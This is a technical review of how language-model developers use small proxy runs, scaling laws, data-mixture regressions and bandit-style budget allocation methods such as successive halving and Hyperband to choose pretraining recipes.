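They then trained a billion-parameter model on about 150 billion tokens with eleven combinations of learning rate and batch size. That is about 130 tokens per parameter, against about 10 in the longest ladder run at that size. The frozen law now overestimated every loss, by 1.02% on average and 1.73% at most. Three of the eleven recipes stand out:

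| Recipe | Peak learning rate | Predicted loss | Measured loss | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest predicted loss | 0.0008 | 2.5138 | 2.5120 | 27.1 |
| Lowest measured loss | 0.003 | 2.5256 | 2.4878 | 27.9 |
| Highest benchmark score | 0.004 | 2.5328 | 2.4941 | 28.0 |

Of the eleven recipes, the one with the lowest predicted loss had the highest measured loss, although its forecast was off by just 0.07%. Ranking the recipes by their forecasts puts only 13 of the 55 pairs in the right order, a decision accuracy of 24%, compared with an average of 50% for guessing. The measured losses were all within 1% of the best, so the average forecast error of 1% was as large as the differences between recipes. The error also grew with the learning rate, so it didn't affect all recipes equally.

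The best learning rate was about 3.6 times the predicted one. Wang and colleagues sensibly recommend the law's predictions only as a starting point for a search. In these runs, before the learning rate began its final decay, the recipe that finished last was in first place and the eventual winner was eighth, which illustrates why Wang and colleagues compare only finished runs.

The benchmark column is weaker evidence. A difference of 0.1 points could easily be noise, and many of the multiple-choice scores were close to the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. Wang and colleagues chose the recipe with the lowest loss.

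### The scaling law that the field corrected

The best-known wrong extrapolation was about how to divide compute between model size and data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI fitted scaling laws to small models and concluded that, for a compute budget C, the best number of parameters grows as about C^0.73, which leaves C^0.27 for tokens. With ten times the compute, a developer following this rule would make its model 5.4 times larger and train it on only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that both should grow at about the same rate, or roughly 3.2 times each for ten times the compute, with about 20 tokens per parameter. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, outperformed DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher, which had used similar compute.

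In the meantime, several developers had trained very large models on too little text. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and about 300 billion training tokens, fewer than two per parameter. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute would have trained a model of about 51 billion parameters on a trillion tokens.

Later studies traced the mistake to details that matter most in small models. Kaplan and colleagues had left embedding parameters, which turn each token into a list of numbers, out of their parameter counts, although these make up a large share of a small model. They had also used the same length of learning-rate warmup for runs of every size. In Lourie and colleagues' experiments, the way of counting parameters made little difference, but letting the learning rate decay cut the extrapolation error by 98%.

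Small tests would not have shown which of the two rules was better. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* calculates that they are similarly efficient within the range Kaplan and colleagues tested and diverge beyond it. At the typical budget of a notable model in 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, following the 2020 rule would take 3.7 times as much compute to reach the same loss. It is unclear how much compute developers wasted by following the 2020 rule, because many never disclosed how they chose their model sizes.

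### Whether gains depend on scale

Some improvements become more valuable as compute grows. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that the transformer, the design behind current language models, has an advantage over the older LSTM, which reads text one token at a time, and that this advantage grows substantially with compute. It found no such growth for most changes made since 2017. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to 2023 budgets gives the transformer a several-hundredfold advantage, but all the models had fewer than 30 million parameters, and the figure depends heavily on the LSTM's fitted exponent.

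In this case a small test would have picked the right winner but understated its margin. A change that does worse at small scale and better at large scale would be more troublesome, because a ladder would reject it at the lowest tier. The paper raises this possibility, but its experiments contain no example. Evidence from released models doesn't help much yet, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates algorithmic progress from model capabilities, had too little data to test in detail whether progress depends on scale.

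### How far careful small experiments can carry

Researchers disagree about how much of this a careful developer can avoid. Lourie and colleagues think small experiments have a bad reputation because they were poorly tuned. With 4 random hyperparameter settings per model size, they could see no scaling law in models of 4 to 34 million parameters. With 64 the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it accurately predicted losses at up to 268 million parameters. Such searches are practical because, at a fixed number of tokens per parameter, a single run at one billion parameters uses as much compute as 1,024 runs at 34 million or 65,536 at 4 million.

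Lourie and colleagues tested their method on a question that had taken the field almost three years to settle: whether a transformer's normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside it in a stable range, belong before or after each block. In about 1,500 runs at up to 134 million parameters, placing them before, as developers now do, was easier to tune and had the lower loss curve over the tested range. However, if the fit allows each design its own loss at unlimited compute, the curves cross beyond that range, and placing the layers after each block gives lower loss. If the fit assumes the same limit for both designs, the curves don't cross. The runs could not show which assumption was right, so the researchers relied on the curves near the data and on ease of tuning. They also knew the accepted answer beforehand, which makes this a weaker test than a real prediction.

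*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) argues that every saving in compute adds an assumption. It treats a change to a recipe like a treatment in a medical trial. The effect is the expected outcome with the change minus the expected outcome without it, for one particular recipe. A small model has a different recipe, so a developer who tests the change on one must assume that the effect stays the same or changes predictably with scale. More small runs make the estimate more precise, but only a larger run can confirm this assumption.

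The two groups agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. König and colleagues grant that scaling laws for pretraining loss work "pretty well", and note that DeepSeek predicted the loss of its 67-billion-parameter model using a thousandth of the model's training compute. Lourie and colleagues warn against extrapolating far. They also limit their method to changes in the model, because changing the data can break the link between loss and capability.

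They mainly disagree about what to do with a change that passes every small-scale check. Lourie and colleagues would apply it to the large model, arguing that failed assumptions usually leave signs in the small runs and that large models are easier to tune. König and colleagues would first want a comparison at larger scale, and that caution seems justified for a flagship run. The largest model in Lourie and colleagues' tests had about 1% of Beam's active parameters, and settings don't always transfer easily to larger models. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (Zhou, Xing and colleagues, 2026) reports clearly different results at 12 billion parameters from two standard ways of transferring them. Reflection's ladder already provides comparisons up to 6 billion active parameters, but nobody has checked the remaining fourfold step in size.

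## Choosing the data mixture with small models

Developers can test most recipe changes by comparing two options, but a data mixture has many possible versions. Each source, such as web pages, code or scientific papers, can supply any share of the training tokens. If shares vary in steps of 10%, three sources allow 66 mixtures and 24 allow about 93 million. Developers therefore train small proxy models, which stand in for a much larger one, on a sample of mixtures and use the results to choose a mixture for the flagship run.

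### The problem

Let w_i be the share of training tokens that comes from source i. The developer wants to

minimize L(N, D, w), with w_1 + w_2 + … + w_m = 1 and no share below zero

where L is the loss of the flagship model, which has N parameters and trains on D tokens. The developer might measure L on validation text or on the correct answers to benchmark questions, or might maximize a benchmark score instead.

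Scarce data also limits the weights. If source i has S_i distinct tokens and the developer accepts at most k passes over them, then w_i can't exceed kS_i/D. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) points out that statisticians already have a theory for problems in which an outcome depends on the proportions of a blend. Much of that theory is about which blends to test, which matters for language models too.

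### Adjusting the weights during a proxy run

An early method changes the weights while a proxy model trains. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, first train a small reference model on a starting mixture. They then train a proxy model of the same size. At each step they calculate the excess loss λ_i for each source, which is how much worse the proxy predicts text from that source than the finished reference model does, counting negative differences as zero. They update each weight by

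w_i ← w_i · e^(λ_i)

and rescale the weights so that they sum to one, with a tiny equal share added for every source. A source with a higher weight then has more influence on the proxy's next update. The mixture for the large model is the average of the weights over the whole run.

A high excess loss means the reference model has learned a source that the proxy has not learned yet. Text that is very easy, or too unpredictable for any model, has little excess loss, so it gets little weight. The method needs no benchmark, which helps a developer who doesn't know what the model will be used for. It also means the developer can't aim the mixture at a particular ability such as coding.

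On the Pile, a public collection of 22 sources, DoReMi raised the share of general web pages from 11% to 61%. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the new weights scored 6.5 percentage points higher on five tasks than one trained on the original weights. But when Xie and colleagues used a proxy model with 1 billion parameters instead of 280 million, most of the added weight went to a different collection of web pages. They suggest that several mixtures may be about equally good. The result could also mean that the chosen mixture depends on the size of the proxy, which would be a problem when applying it to a much larger model.

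### Regression from many small runs

*RegMix* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses many short runs instead of one long one. It draws several hundred random mixtures, trains a tiny model on each, and fits a regression that predicts a model's loss from its mixture. The regression then predicts the loss for a huge number of untested mixtures in seconds. The large model trains on the average of the 100 mixtures with the lowest predicted loss.

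The method assumes that mixtures rank in the same order at every model size and training length. To test this, Liu and colleagues trained 512 models with 1 million parameters and used them to predict how 64 new mixtures would rank. The correlation between the predicted ranking and the results of billion-parameter models was 0.97, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. However, random mixtures, like many of the pairs in *DataDecide*, are easier to rank than the few best ones a developer has to choose between.

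The benchmark results were more modest. The RegMix mixture averaged 47.3 on 14 benchmarks, compared with 45.1 for the Pile's original human-chosen weights and 46.8 for DoReMi's. Training only on the Pile's general web pages also averaged 46.8, so a developer could have gotten about three-quarters of RegMix's gain over the human-chosen weights without training any proxy models.

Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, question whether such tiny proxies are reliable. In their tests, the mixture rankings from models with 1 million parameters had a correlation of only 0.73 with those from billion-parameter models, while models with 15 million or more reached about 0.9. They also found from the public RegMix code that its "1M" models had closer to 15 million parameters. Liu and colleagues had left embedding parameters out of their count, which probably explains the difference. If so, RegMix's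 proxies were large enough, but the runs took more compute than the reported 2% of a billion-parameter run.

### A worked example with three sources

All the numbers in this example are invented. A developer has web pages, code and scientific papers, and trains four proxy models:

| Proxy run | Web | Code | Papers | Loss (bits per byte) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 10% | 10% | 1.000 |
| 2 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.960 |
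| 3 | 60% | 10% | 30% | 0.984 |
| 4 | 40% | 30% | 30% | 0.952 |

Web pages make up whatever the other two sources leave, so the regression needs only the shares of code, c, and papers, p. The two runs with 30% code have an average loss of 0.956, and the two with 10% have 0.992. The loss therefore falls by 0.036 when code's share rises by 0.2, which gives a coefficient of −0.18. The same calculation for papers gives −0.06. The fitted line is

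L = 1.022 − 0.18c − 0.06p

and it misses each measured loss by 0.002.

The formula predicts the lowest loss for training on nothing but code, because it is linear and each extra token of code lowers the predicted loss by the same amount. The limits on repetition rule this mixture out. Suppose the flagship run needs 10 trillion tokens, there are 1 trillion distinct tokens of code and 0.5 trillion of papers, and the developer accepts four passes over the data. Code can then supply at most 40% of the mixture and papers at most 20%. Using as much code as the limit allows, and then as much text from papers, gives a mixture of 40% code, 20% papers and 40% web pages, with a predicted loss of 0.938.

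This is lower than any measured loss, but no proxy had more than 30% code, so the developer would be extrapolating. *LinMix* (Baniecki, Biecek and Pawelczyk, 2026) avoids extrapolation by setting nearly every source in a proxy run to either zero or its limit. In the example, the runs would use 0% or 40% code and 0% or 20% papers, so the recommended mixture would be one of those tested. Code's share would also vary twice as much, so the same noise would cause half the error in its coefficient.

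Baniecki and colleagues found that this design did about as well as random sampling, or better, when there were 24 sources. With 288 narrower sources, it was the only design that gave a usable fit, and the resulting models were 11% more accurate on average than those from the best rival method. Training the 1,024 proxy models for this, each with 60 million parameters, took nearly four times the compute of the billion-parameter model they were meant to improve, so such a search makes sense only before a much larger run.

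Another way to get more from each proxy is to use its losses from throughout training, not just the final one. *RegMix-D* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses them to plan a mixture that changes during the run. It outperformed RegMix with a quarter of the proxy compute.

### Fitted mixing laws

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*, looked for a formula that describes how loss depends on the mixture. They settled on

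L_i = c_i + k_i · exp(t_i1·w_1 + t_i2·w_2 + … + t_im·w_m)

for the loss on validation text of type i. The constant c_i is the loss that no change of mixture can remove, and k_i sets the size of the rest. A negative t_ij means that training on source j lowers the loss on text i. Each further increase in a helpful source lowers the loss by less than the one before.

For a single type of text, this law still predicts the lowest loss when the mixture contains as much as possible of one source. A balanced mixture comes from minimizing the sum of the laws for several types. Suppose two sources are each useful only for their own type of text, and the removable losses are e^(−2w) and e^(−2(1−w)). Their sum is 1.14 with only one source and 0.74 with half of each.

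Unlike Liu and colleagues, Ye and colleagues didn't assume that the ranking of mixtures stays the same as models grow. They trained models of four sizes, from 70 million to 410 million parameters, on each of 20 mixtures. For each mixture they fitted one scaling law to extrapolate the loss from 30 billion training tokens to 100 billion, and another to extrapolate it to a model with 1 billion parameters. They then fitted the mixing law to the predicted losses at the target size.

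A billion-parameter model trained on the chosen mixture matched the default mixture's final result in 73% of the steps. But by the formula C = 6ND, the proxy runs used about six times as much compute as training that model. The same experiments would use only about 0.1% of the compute of a run like Beam's, although the developer would have to extrapolate from 410 million parameters to 23.4 billion.

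Researchers have not settled on one formula. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) includes model size in its formula and reports gains on models with up to 55 billion parameters, though only 1.2 billion of them are active. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) found that an extended linear regression chose better mixtures than either RegMix or the exponential law in all four of its settings. A plausible reason for the disagreement, from Chen and colleagues, is that the best formula depends on how many proxy runs there are to fit it. With 24 data sources, the exponential law fitted best once there were about 75 runs, while another formula did better with 25.

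### What developers use in practice

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes how Ai2 used regression to choose the data mixture for its open models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. The team used about five proxy models per data source, each with 30 million parameters and trained on 3 billion tokens. It fitted a separate formula to predict loss on each benchmark task, then searched for the mixture with the lowest average predicted loss, without repeating any source more than about four to seven times.

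The data sources kept changing during this work. Recomputing the whole mixture after each change would have taken a lot of compute, so the team froze the proportions it had already chosen, treated that mixture as one source, and searched only for the shares of the new material. It did this in three rounds. The first round set the shares of 24 web topics using an older public dataset, because Ai2's own web data wasn't ready and the team expected the results to carry over. The second fixed code at 25% by hand and optimized only the shares of programming languages within it. The third added the scientific papers, which arrived last.

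In a test with billion-parameter models, the chosen web mixture lowered the loss by an average of 0.056 bits per byte compared with using each topic in proportion to its size. The loss rose on 13 of 54 tasks, but never by more than 0.035. In a longer series of tests, Chen and colleagues found that reusing old proportions kept 95% of the gain from a full recomputation and needed 74% fewer proxy runs.

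They also found that billion-parameter models did better when the search for a mixture included a penalty for straying from the sources' natural proportions, even though this made the predicted loss worse. The penalty helps because an unrestricted search tends to pick mixtures whose loss the regression underestimates.

The table lists the compute used and the gain reported for each method. The compute shares in the last three rows are calculated with C = 6ND. The gains are not directly comparable because each study used its own baseline.

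| Method | Proxy runs | Proxy compute as a share of the final run | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoReMi (Xie and colleagues) | 2 of 280 million parameters | 8% of an 8-billion-parameter run | baseline accuracy in 38% of the steps |
| RegMix (Liu and colleagues) | 512 of 1 million | 2% of a 1-billion run, probably an underestimate | 2.2 points over human weights, 0.5 over web pages alone |
| Mixing laws (Ye and colleagues) | 20 mixtures at each of 4 sizes, plus 20 extra small runs | about 600% of a 1-billion run | baseline loss in 73% of the steps |
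| LinMix, 288 sources (Baniecki and colleagues) | 1,024 of 60 million | about 380% of a 1-billion run | 11% higher accuracy than the best rival method |
| Web topics for *Olmo 3* | about 120 of 30 million | about 0.03% of a 7-billion run on 6 trillion tokens | 0.056 bits per byte, tested at 1 billion |

Larger proxies may be necessary for harder skills. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) argues that tiny proxies become inaccurate for mathematics and code because they are trained too little to learn either. The coding company Poolside used much larger proxies. Its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes AutoMixer, a tool introduced for Laguna XS.2, which has 3 billion active parameters. AutoMixer fits regressions to about 60 proxies of roughly half a billion parameters, each trained on about 60 billion tokens. Training these proxies took about 2% of the compute used to pretrain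 XS.2, a far larger share than Ai2 spent.

### Why identical settings can be unfair

These methods usually train every proxy with the same learning rate and other hyperparameters, so that only the data differs. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, argue that this can lead a team to choose the wrong data. Each dataset, like each architecture, has its own best hyperparameters, and the team that trains the flagship will tune them for whichever dataset it receives. The data team should therefore compare datasets by the loss each would reach with its own best hyperparameters.

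In one experiment, researchers compared a public web dataset with a more strictly deduplicated version of it. On a 125-million-parameter model, the original was better at one common learning rate, and the stricter version was better at a slightly higher one. A data team's choice between the two would therefore have depended on which learning rate it happened to use.

Tuning the settings separately for every dataset would fix this, but it multiplies the number of runs. Wang, Wu and colleagues propose a cheaper remedy, which is to train the proxies with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, typically between 10^−6 and 10^−5. Their explanation starts from a single training step. With learning rate η, the change in validation loss is approximately

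−aη + ½bη²

The coefficient a measures how closely the update from the training data points in the direction that would lower the validation loss. The second term, with b, reflects how the loss surface curves along that update. Suppose, with invented numbers, that dataset A has a = 1.0 and b = 4, while dataset B has a = 0.9 and b = 2. At η = 0.01, A lowers the loss more, by 0.0098 compared with 0.0089 for B. At η = 0.2, B lowers it more, by 0.14 compared with 0.12 for A. When η is tiny, the squared term almost vanishes and the ranking depends only on a.

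This doesn't yet show that the dataset with the higher a will also win after full tuning on a large model. Wang, Wu and colleagues prove a version of that claim for random-feature models, a simplified kind of network. For real language models, they tested it experimentally on 23 datasets that differed in mixture, filtering, removal of duplicates or origin. They tuned the larger models separately for each dataset, and the study took more than 20,000 runs. With standard learning rates, the dataset rankings from three kinds of small model had correlations below 0.75 with the ranking from the tuned larger model. With tiny learning rates, all three correlations were above 0.92. At the standard rate, a team that trained only the small models' top few choices at larger scale could end up with a validation loss more than 0.25 above the best available.

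This check is attractive for a data team because the improvement is large and it needs no extra runs. But the largest models tested had 1 billion parameters, and none of the runs repeated data. The method also makes the choice of validation text more important, because *a* largely measures how similar the training data is to that text. A dataset could rank first by resembling the validation set without making the model more capable.

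### How many passes over a scarce source

Short proxy runs hardly repeat any data unless the developer shrinks the data pool, as Reflection does with data-limited subsampling. Developers therefore usually take their limit on passes over the data, often about four, from separate research. This limit has a large effect on the recommended mixture. As Chen and colleagues raised it from two passes, the recommended share of software-development pages rose steadily.

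The right number of passes also depends on model size. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* found that the ranking of 24 and 36 passes reversed between model sizes. Each run took 80% of its tokens from a scarce collection of 100 million tokens and the rest from general web text. Among the study's larger models, those with 520 million parameters did better with 8 passes over a collection of mathematical text than with 16, by about 0.5 nats (a nat is about 1.4 bits), while using half as many training tokens. Eight passes beat 16 in all twelve pairs of runs, and also beat four.

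The paper explains this with two opposing effects. Longer training lowers the loss, while seeing the same text again and again raises the loss on new text of the same kind. In its model, the loss at size N after r passes depends on

U(r) + N^q · V(r)

where U falls as r increases, V rises, and q is positive. The harm from repetition therefore grows faster with model size than the benefit, and the best number of passes falls. Under this model, any two repetition counts can change places at most once as models grow.

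The paper uses small models to shortlist pass counts rather than predict a single best one. For each of seven counts, it measures how far the loss is above the lowest loss at 35, 50 and 80 million parameters, extends that trend to the target size and keeps the three most promising counts. On medical papers and court opinions, the shortlists included the best of the seven counts at 520 million parameters. Reusing the best count from the 80-million-parameter models would have raised the loss by 0.85 and 2.49 nats respectively. The shortlist method would have used 66% less compute than testing all seven counts at the larger size. Predicting a single count was less reliable. For the mathematical text, a simple formula recommended four passes at 520 million parameters, but eight was better.

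A developer can't train three flagship models to choose from such a shortlist, but it could compare the three candidates at the top tier of its ladder. It should be careful about assuming that larger models always need fewer passes. The largest model in these experiments had about one distinct token from the scarce collection for every five parameters, whereas Beam had nearly 600 distinct tokens for every active parameter. More passes also meant longer training in these experiments. Another study cited in the paper kept tokens per parameter fixed and found that the best number of passes rose slightly with model size.

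## Dividing a compute budget among many candidates

A developer with dozens of candidate recipes can give each one a short test, give a few long tests, or start with many and drop most along the way. With short tests, the developer can try more candidates but ranks them less reliably. Statisticians have studied versions of this problem since the late 1950s, and developers now use some of the resulting methods to tune language models.

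### Finding the best option

In the multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines, a player repeatedly chooses one of several options, called arms. Each arm gives a random reward whose average the player doesn't know. The player tries to collect as much reward as possible while learning which arm is best. The usual measure of performance is cumulative regret, the gap between the best arm's average reward and that of the arm played, summed over all rounds.

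In best-option identification, the player uses the rounds only to learn, and then has to name one arm. Only that final choice counts, so the measure is simple regret:

r = μ* − μ_J

Here μ* is the highest average reward and μ_J is the average reward of arm J, the one the player names. *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) compares a trial of treatments for a severe disease with a test of skin creams. Cumulative regret matters in the disease trial because every patient who gets a bad treatment suffers, whereas a cosmetics company cares only about the cream it will eventually sell. Testing recipes is more like testing creams, because a small run uses about as much compute with a bad recipe as with a good one, and nobody will use either model.

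Bubeck and colleagues proved that keeping cumulative regret low conflicts with making a good final choice. A strategy with very low cumulative regret seldom tries arms that look inferior, so it is slow to correct a misjudgment. Over many rounds, trying every arm the same number of times leads to a better final choice. Developers usually have only a few rounds, and in that case concentrating on the leading arms can still work better.

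The candidates closest to the best one take the most trials to tell apart from it. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) gives the difficulty of finding the best candidate as the sum of 1/Δ² over all the inferior ones, where Δ is the gap between a candidate's average score and the best candidate's. A candidate 1 point behind adds 100 times as much to this sum as one 10 points behind, but choosing it by mistake loses only a tenth as many points. A developer should therefore use compute to rule out bad candidates rather than to find the exact winner among near-equals.

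### Successive halving

With training runs, playing an arm again means training the same candidate for longer. Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, showed that an existing bandit method, successive halving, works in this setting too. It gives every candidate the same small budget, drops the worse half, gives the survivors more, and repeats until one is left. Many versions keep the best third instead of the best half, as in this example with 27 candidates:

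| Stage | Candidates | Units of compute each | Cost if every run starts afresh | Cost if runs resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 1 | 27 | 27 |
| 2 | 9 | 3 | 27 | 18 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 27 | 18 |
| 4 | 1 | 27 | 27 | 18 |
| Total | | | 108 | 81 |

Testing all 27 candidates in full would take 27 × 27 = 729 units, so successive halving saves about 85% even if every run starts from scratch. Runs have to start from scratch when the stages are tiers of a scaling ladder, because a developer usually can't turn a small model into a larger one by training it further. At a fixed number of tokens per parameter, three times the compute is enough to train a model about 1.7 times as large. A ladder ending at 6 billion active parameters would then have stages at about 1.2, 2, 3.5 and 6 billion.

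The method works if early losses are close enough to final ones. Suppose one candidate will finish at a loss of 2.50 and another at 2.54. Once each is less than 0.02 from its final loss, their order can't change. Much worse candidates can be distinguished from the best sooner, so the early stages can be short. But nobody knows beforehand how quickly a loss will approach its final value. As Jamieson and Talwalkar point out, it is therefore never possible to verify that the chosen candidate is the best, or even close to the best.

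Noise can affect which of the last candidates wins in successive halving. *Faynt* (2026), which trained models to play the video game Super Smash Bros. Melee, used the method on eight recipes for a model with 10 million parameters. The winner's loss was 0.000026 lower than the runner-up's, about as much as the loss varied when the researchers evaluated the same weights again. The winner then got worse as training continued. The researchers retrained both finalists from scratch and chose the runner-up.

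### Hyperband's hedge

Successive halving leaves the developer to decide how early to start cutting. With a fixed budget, starting with more candidates means giving each a shorter first test. Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2016), in *Hyperband*, hedge by running successive halving several times, with a different balance each time. They call each run a bracket and draw new random candidates for it. For a maximum of 27 units per candidate, keeping the best third at each cut, their formula gives four brackets:

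| Candidates at the start | Tests, as candidates × units | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 27 × 1, 9 × 3, 3 × 9, 1 × 27 | 108 |
| 12 | 12 × 3, 4 × 9, 1 × 27 | 99 |
| 6 | 6 × 9, 2 × 27 | 108 |
| 4 | 4 × 27 | 108 |

The total is 423 units for 49 candidates, roughly four times the compute of the first bracket alone. In tests on three sets of images, Hyperband found good settings more than 20 times as fast as random search. But on two of the three, repeating the bracket with the earliest cuts did even better, so the other brackets were unnecessary there. Running all the brackets is more useful when a developer has no experience with similar candidates.

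### When the eventual winner starts slowly

Candidates' learning curves, which show how loss falls during training, can cross for several reasons, including different learning rates. As an invented example, suppose candidate A has a loss of 2.40 + 0.60/√t after t units of compute, and each of its 26 rivals has a loss of about 2.50 + 0.35/√t.

| Units of compute | Loss of A | Loss of each rival |
|---|---|---|
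| 1 | 3.00 | 2.85 |
| 3 | 2.75 | 2.70 |
| 9 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| 27 | 2.52 | 2.57 |

A is last after one unit, so successive halving drops it at the first stage. The developer's final loss is 0.05 higher than necessary, and a rival would have to train about 19 times as long to make up the difference. Hyperband only partly solves this. If A is one of its 49 candidates, it survives only in the two brackets whose first test lasts at least nine units. Those brackets contain ten candidates, so A has about a 20% chance of being in one of them.

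The developers of the Falcon models risked this mistake. According to *Scaling with Collapse* (Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), they chose the final learning rate by continuing whichever run was ahead after the warmup. The same rule, applied just before the learning rate's final decay, would have picked the worst of the eleven recipes that Wang and colleagues compared.

### Predicting the rest of the curve

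Learning-curve extrapolation compares the losses that candidates are likely to reach instead of those they have reached so far. The developer fits a formula to the first part of each curve and extends it. In the example, a developer who knew that the losses fall with 1/√t could calculate both curves from the measurements at one and three units. The forecast losses at 27 units would be 2.52 for A and 2.57 for its rivals, so A would survive even though it was still behind.

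The forecast depends on the assumed formula. If the developer wrongly assumed that losses fall with 1/t, the same two measurements would give forecasts of 2.634 for A and 2.636 for its rivals, which are too close to be useful. Extrapolation can also overrate a candidate that starts slowly. Zhou and colleagues extended the curves of a 2-billion-parameter model from 120 billion training tokens to about 200 billion. The forecasts were accurate for three of the four learning rates. The fourth rate was far too low, so the loss was still falling steeply at 120 billion tokens, and the fitted curve didn't level off as it should have.

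Freeze-thaw optimization combines extrapolation with the ability to pause runs and resume them later, so a bad early decision needn't be final. Rakotoarison, Adriaensen and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Freeze-Thaw Bayesian Optimization for Hyperparameter Optimization*, trained a neural network on artificial learning curves. Given the partial curves of real candidates and their settings, the network predicts how each is likely to continue and how uncertain the prediction is. At each step, the method trains the candidate with the largest value of

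P(performance after h more steps > T)

where T is slightly above the best performance so far. A short horizon h favors candidates that may take the lead soon, and a long one gives slow starters a chance. The researchers draw h and T at random each time, which worked more reliably than any fixed rule they tried. A slow starter can still stay paused forever if the network keeps predicting that it will remain behind.

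Rakotoarison and colleagues conceded that pretraining a language model, where a developer can run very few trials, remained a challenge for their method. A recent successor, *ICICLE* (Fredsgaard, Andersen and Schmidt, 2026), tested a much smaller network on 86 image-classification tasks. Its method had an average regret of 0.103, on a scale where 0 is the best result available for a task and 1 is the worst. A rival that had trained on related tasks averaged 0.133.

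Bergsma and colleagues developed an extrapolation method specifically for pretraining. They found that loss curves from models of different sizes have nearly the same shape, once divided by their final loss, if three things match: the learning-rate schedule, the tokens per parameter and a quantity they call the timescale,

τ = B/(ηλD)

where B is the batch size, η the learning rate, λ the weight decay and D the number of training tokens. The timescale is roughly the share of the run over which the optimizer averages its updates. Candidates with different timescales have differently shaped curves, which may cross.

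The method gets the expected shape of the loss curve from small models. The developer either trains one small model to completion for each combination of the three quantities or uses a formula fitted to earlier small runs. The developer then trains each large candidate for part of its run and predicts its final loss by finding the value that best fits the partial run to the expected shape. The developer chooses the candidate with the lowest predicted loss. Because the small runs go through the whole learning-rate schedule, the expected shape includes the drop in loss at the end, which an ordinary fitted curve would miss.

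Bergsma and colleagues tested this by varying the weight decay of models with 1.7 billion and 3.3 billion parameters. Choosing the setting with the lowest predicted loss, after 30% of training for the smaller model and 10% for the larger, gave almost the same final loss as the best setting. Choosing the setting with the lowest loss so far failed for the smaller model. With eight settings, stopping all of them at 30% and finishing only the chosen one would use as much compute as 3.1 full runs instead of eight, a saving of about 60%.

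### Using results at one scale to choose the next test

Multi-fidelity Bayesian optimization also chooses which candidate to test next and how much compute to use for the test. Fidelity is how closely a test resembles the full run in size, training length and data. The method usually fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the result for every combination of candidate and fidelity, with a margin of uncertainty. The model assumes that similar candidates tested at similar fidelities will have similar results.

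Two tests of one candidate show how a cheap result informs an expensive one. Suppose that, across candidates, small-scale results x and large-scale results y have averages m_x and m_y, standard deviations σ_x and σ_y, and correlation ρ. After seeing x, the forecast for y is

m_y + ρ(σ_y/σ_x)(x − m_x)

and its standard deviation falls from σ_y to σ_y√(1 − ρ²). With a correlation of 0.9, the small test removes 56% of the uncertainty. With a correlation of 0.5, it removes only 13%.

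Yen, Siah and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixture Optimization*, used such a model to choose data mixtures. Each test has a mixture w, a model size m and a number of training steps z. If y* is the lowest loss so far and f the loss that the test will produce, the next test is the one with the highest value of

E[max(y* − f, 0)] / c(m, z)

A test's score is its expected improvement over y* divided by c, the compute it uses. The expected improvement counts any result worse than y* as zero. A test with an expected improvement of 0.004 that uses 10 units of compute scores 0.0004. A test with an expected improvement of 0.001 that uses 1 unit scores 0.001, so it runs first.

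This rule scores a test by how good a model it produces, but a small test is valuable only for what it reveals about the large model. Yen and colleagues suggest trying the knowledge gradient, a rule that instead scores a test by how much it is expected to improve the final choice.

This method can also fail when curves cross. Candidate A's poor result after one unit would lower the 27-unit forecasts for A and similar candidates, because the model has learned that results at the two fidelities usually agree. The method might then never run the longer test that would correct the error.

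Yen and colleagues found the best mixtures 2.6 to 3.3 times as fast as Hyperband and random search did, but they made this comparison in a simulator. They trained 472 models of 20 million to 1 billion parameters for just 196 steps each, then fitted a small neural network to predict the results of other runs. They also let only their own method use models smaller than the target, so part of the speedup comes from using small models rather than from choosing tests better.

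Their real runs provide more direct evidence on which tests are useful. When they added results from 700-million-parameter models to those from billion-parameter models, they could predict 96% of the variation in the Wikipedia loss, up from 75%. Adding still smaller models didn't help. With the same compute, 32 short runs also led to better predictions than 16 runs more than twice as long.

### Savings on language models

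Researchers have mostly used these methods for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, where full runs take little enough compute to repeat. In *Rethinking Bayesian Optimization for Co-optimizing LLM Training Configurations* (2026), Chen, Leong and colleagues searched for the best combination of data mixture and settings for fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Their budget of 50,000 training steps was enough for 50 full runs. They completed only 30 and trained a network on them to predict a run's final score from its first 100 steps. They used the remaining 20,000 steps for 200 short trials.

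In their analysis, the predictor's error shrinks with the square root of the number of full runs, but each full run uses as much compute as ten short trials. Their bound on average regret is lowest with about 25 to 35 full runs. With 30, the method found better settings than ordinary and multi-fidelity Bayesian optimization on all six tasks. The researchers also saw that bad data mixtures made scores fall during training. Freeze-thaw methods that assume steady improvement would misjudge those runs.

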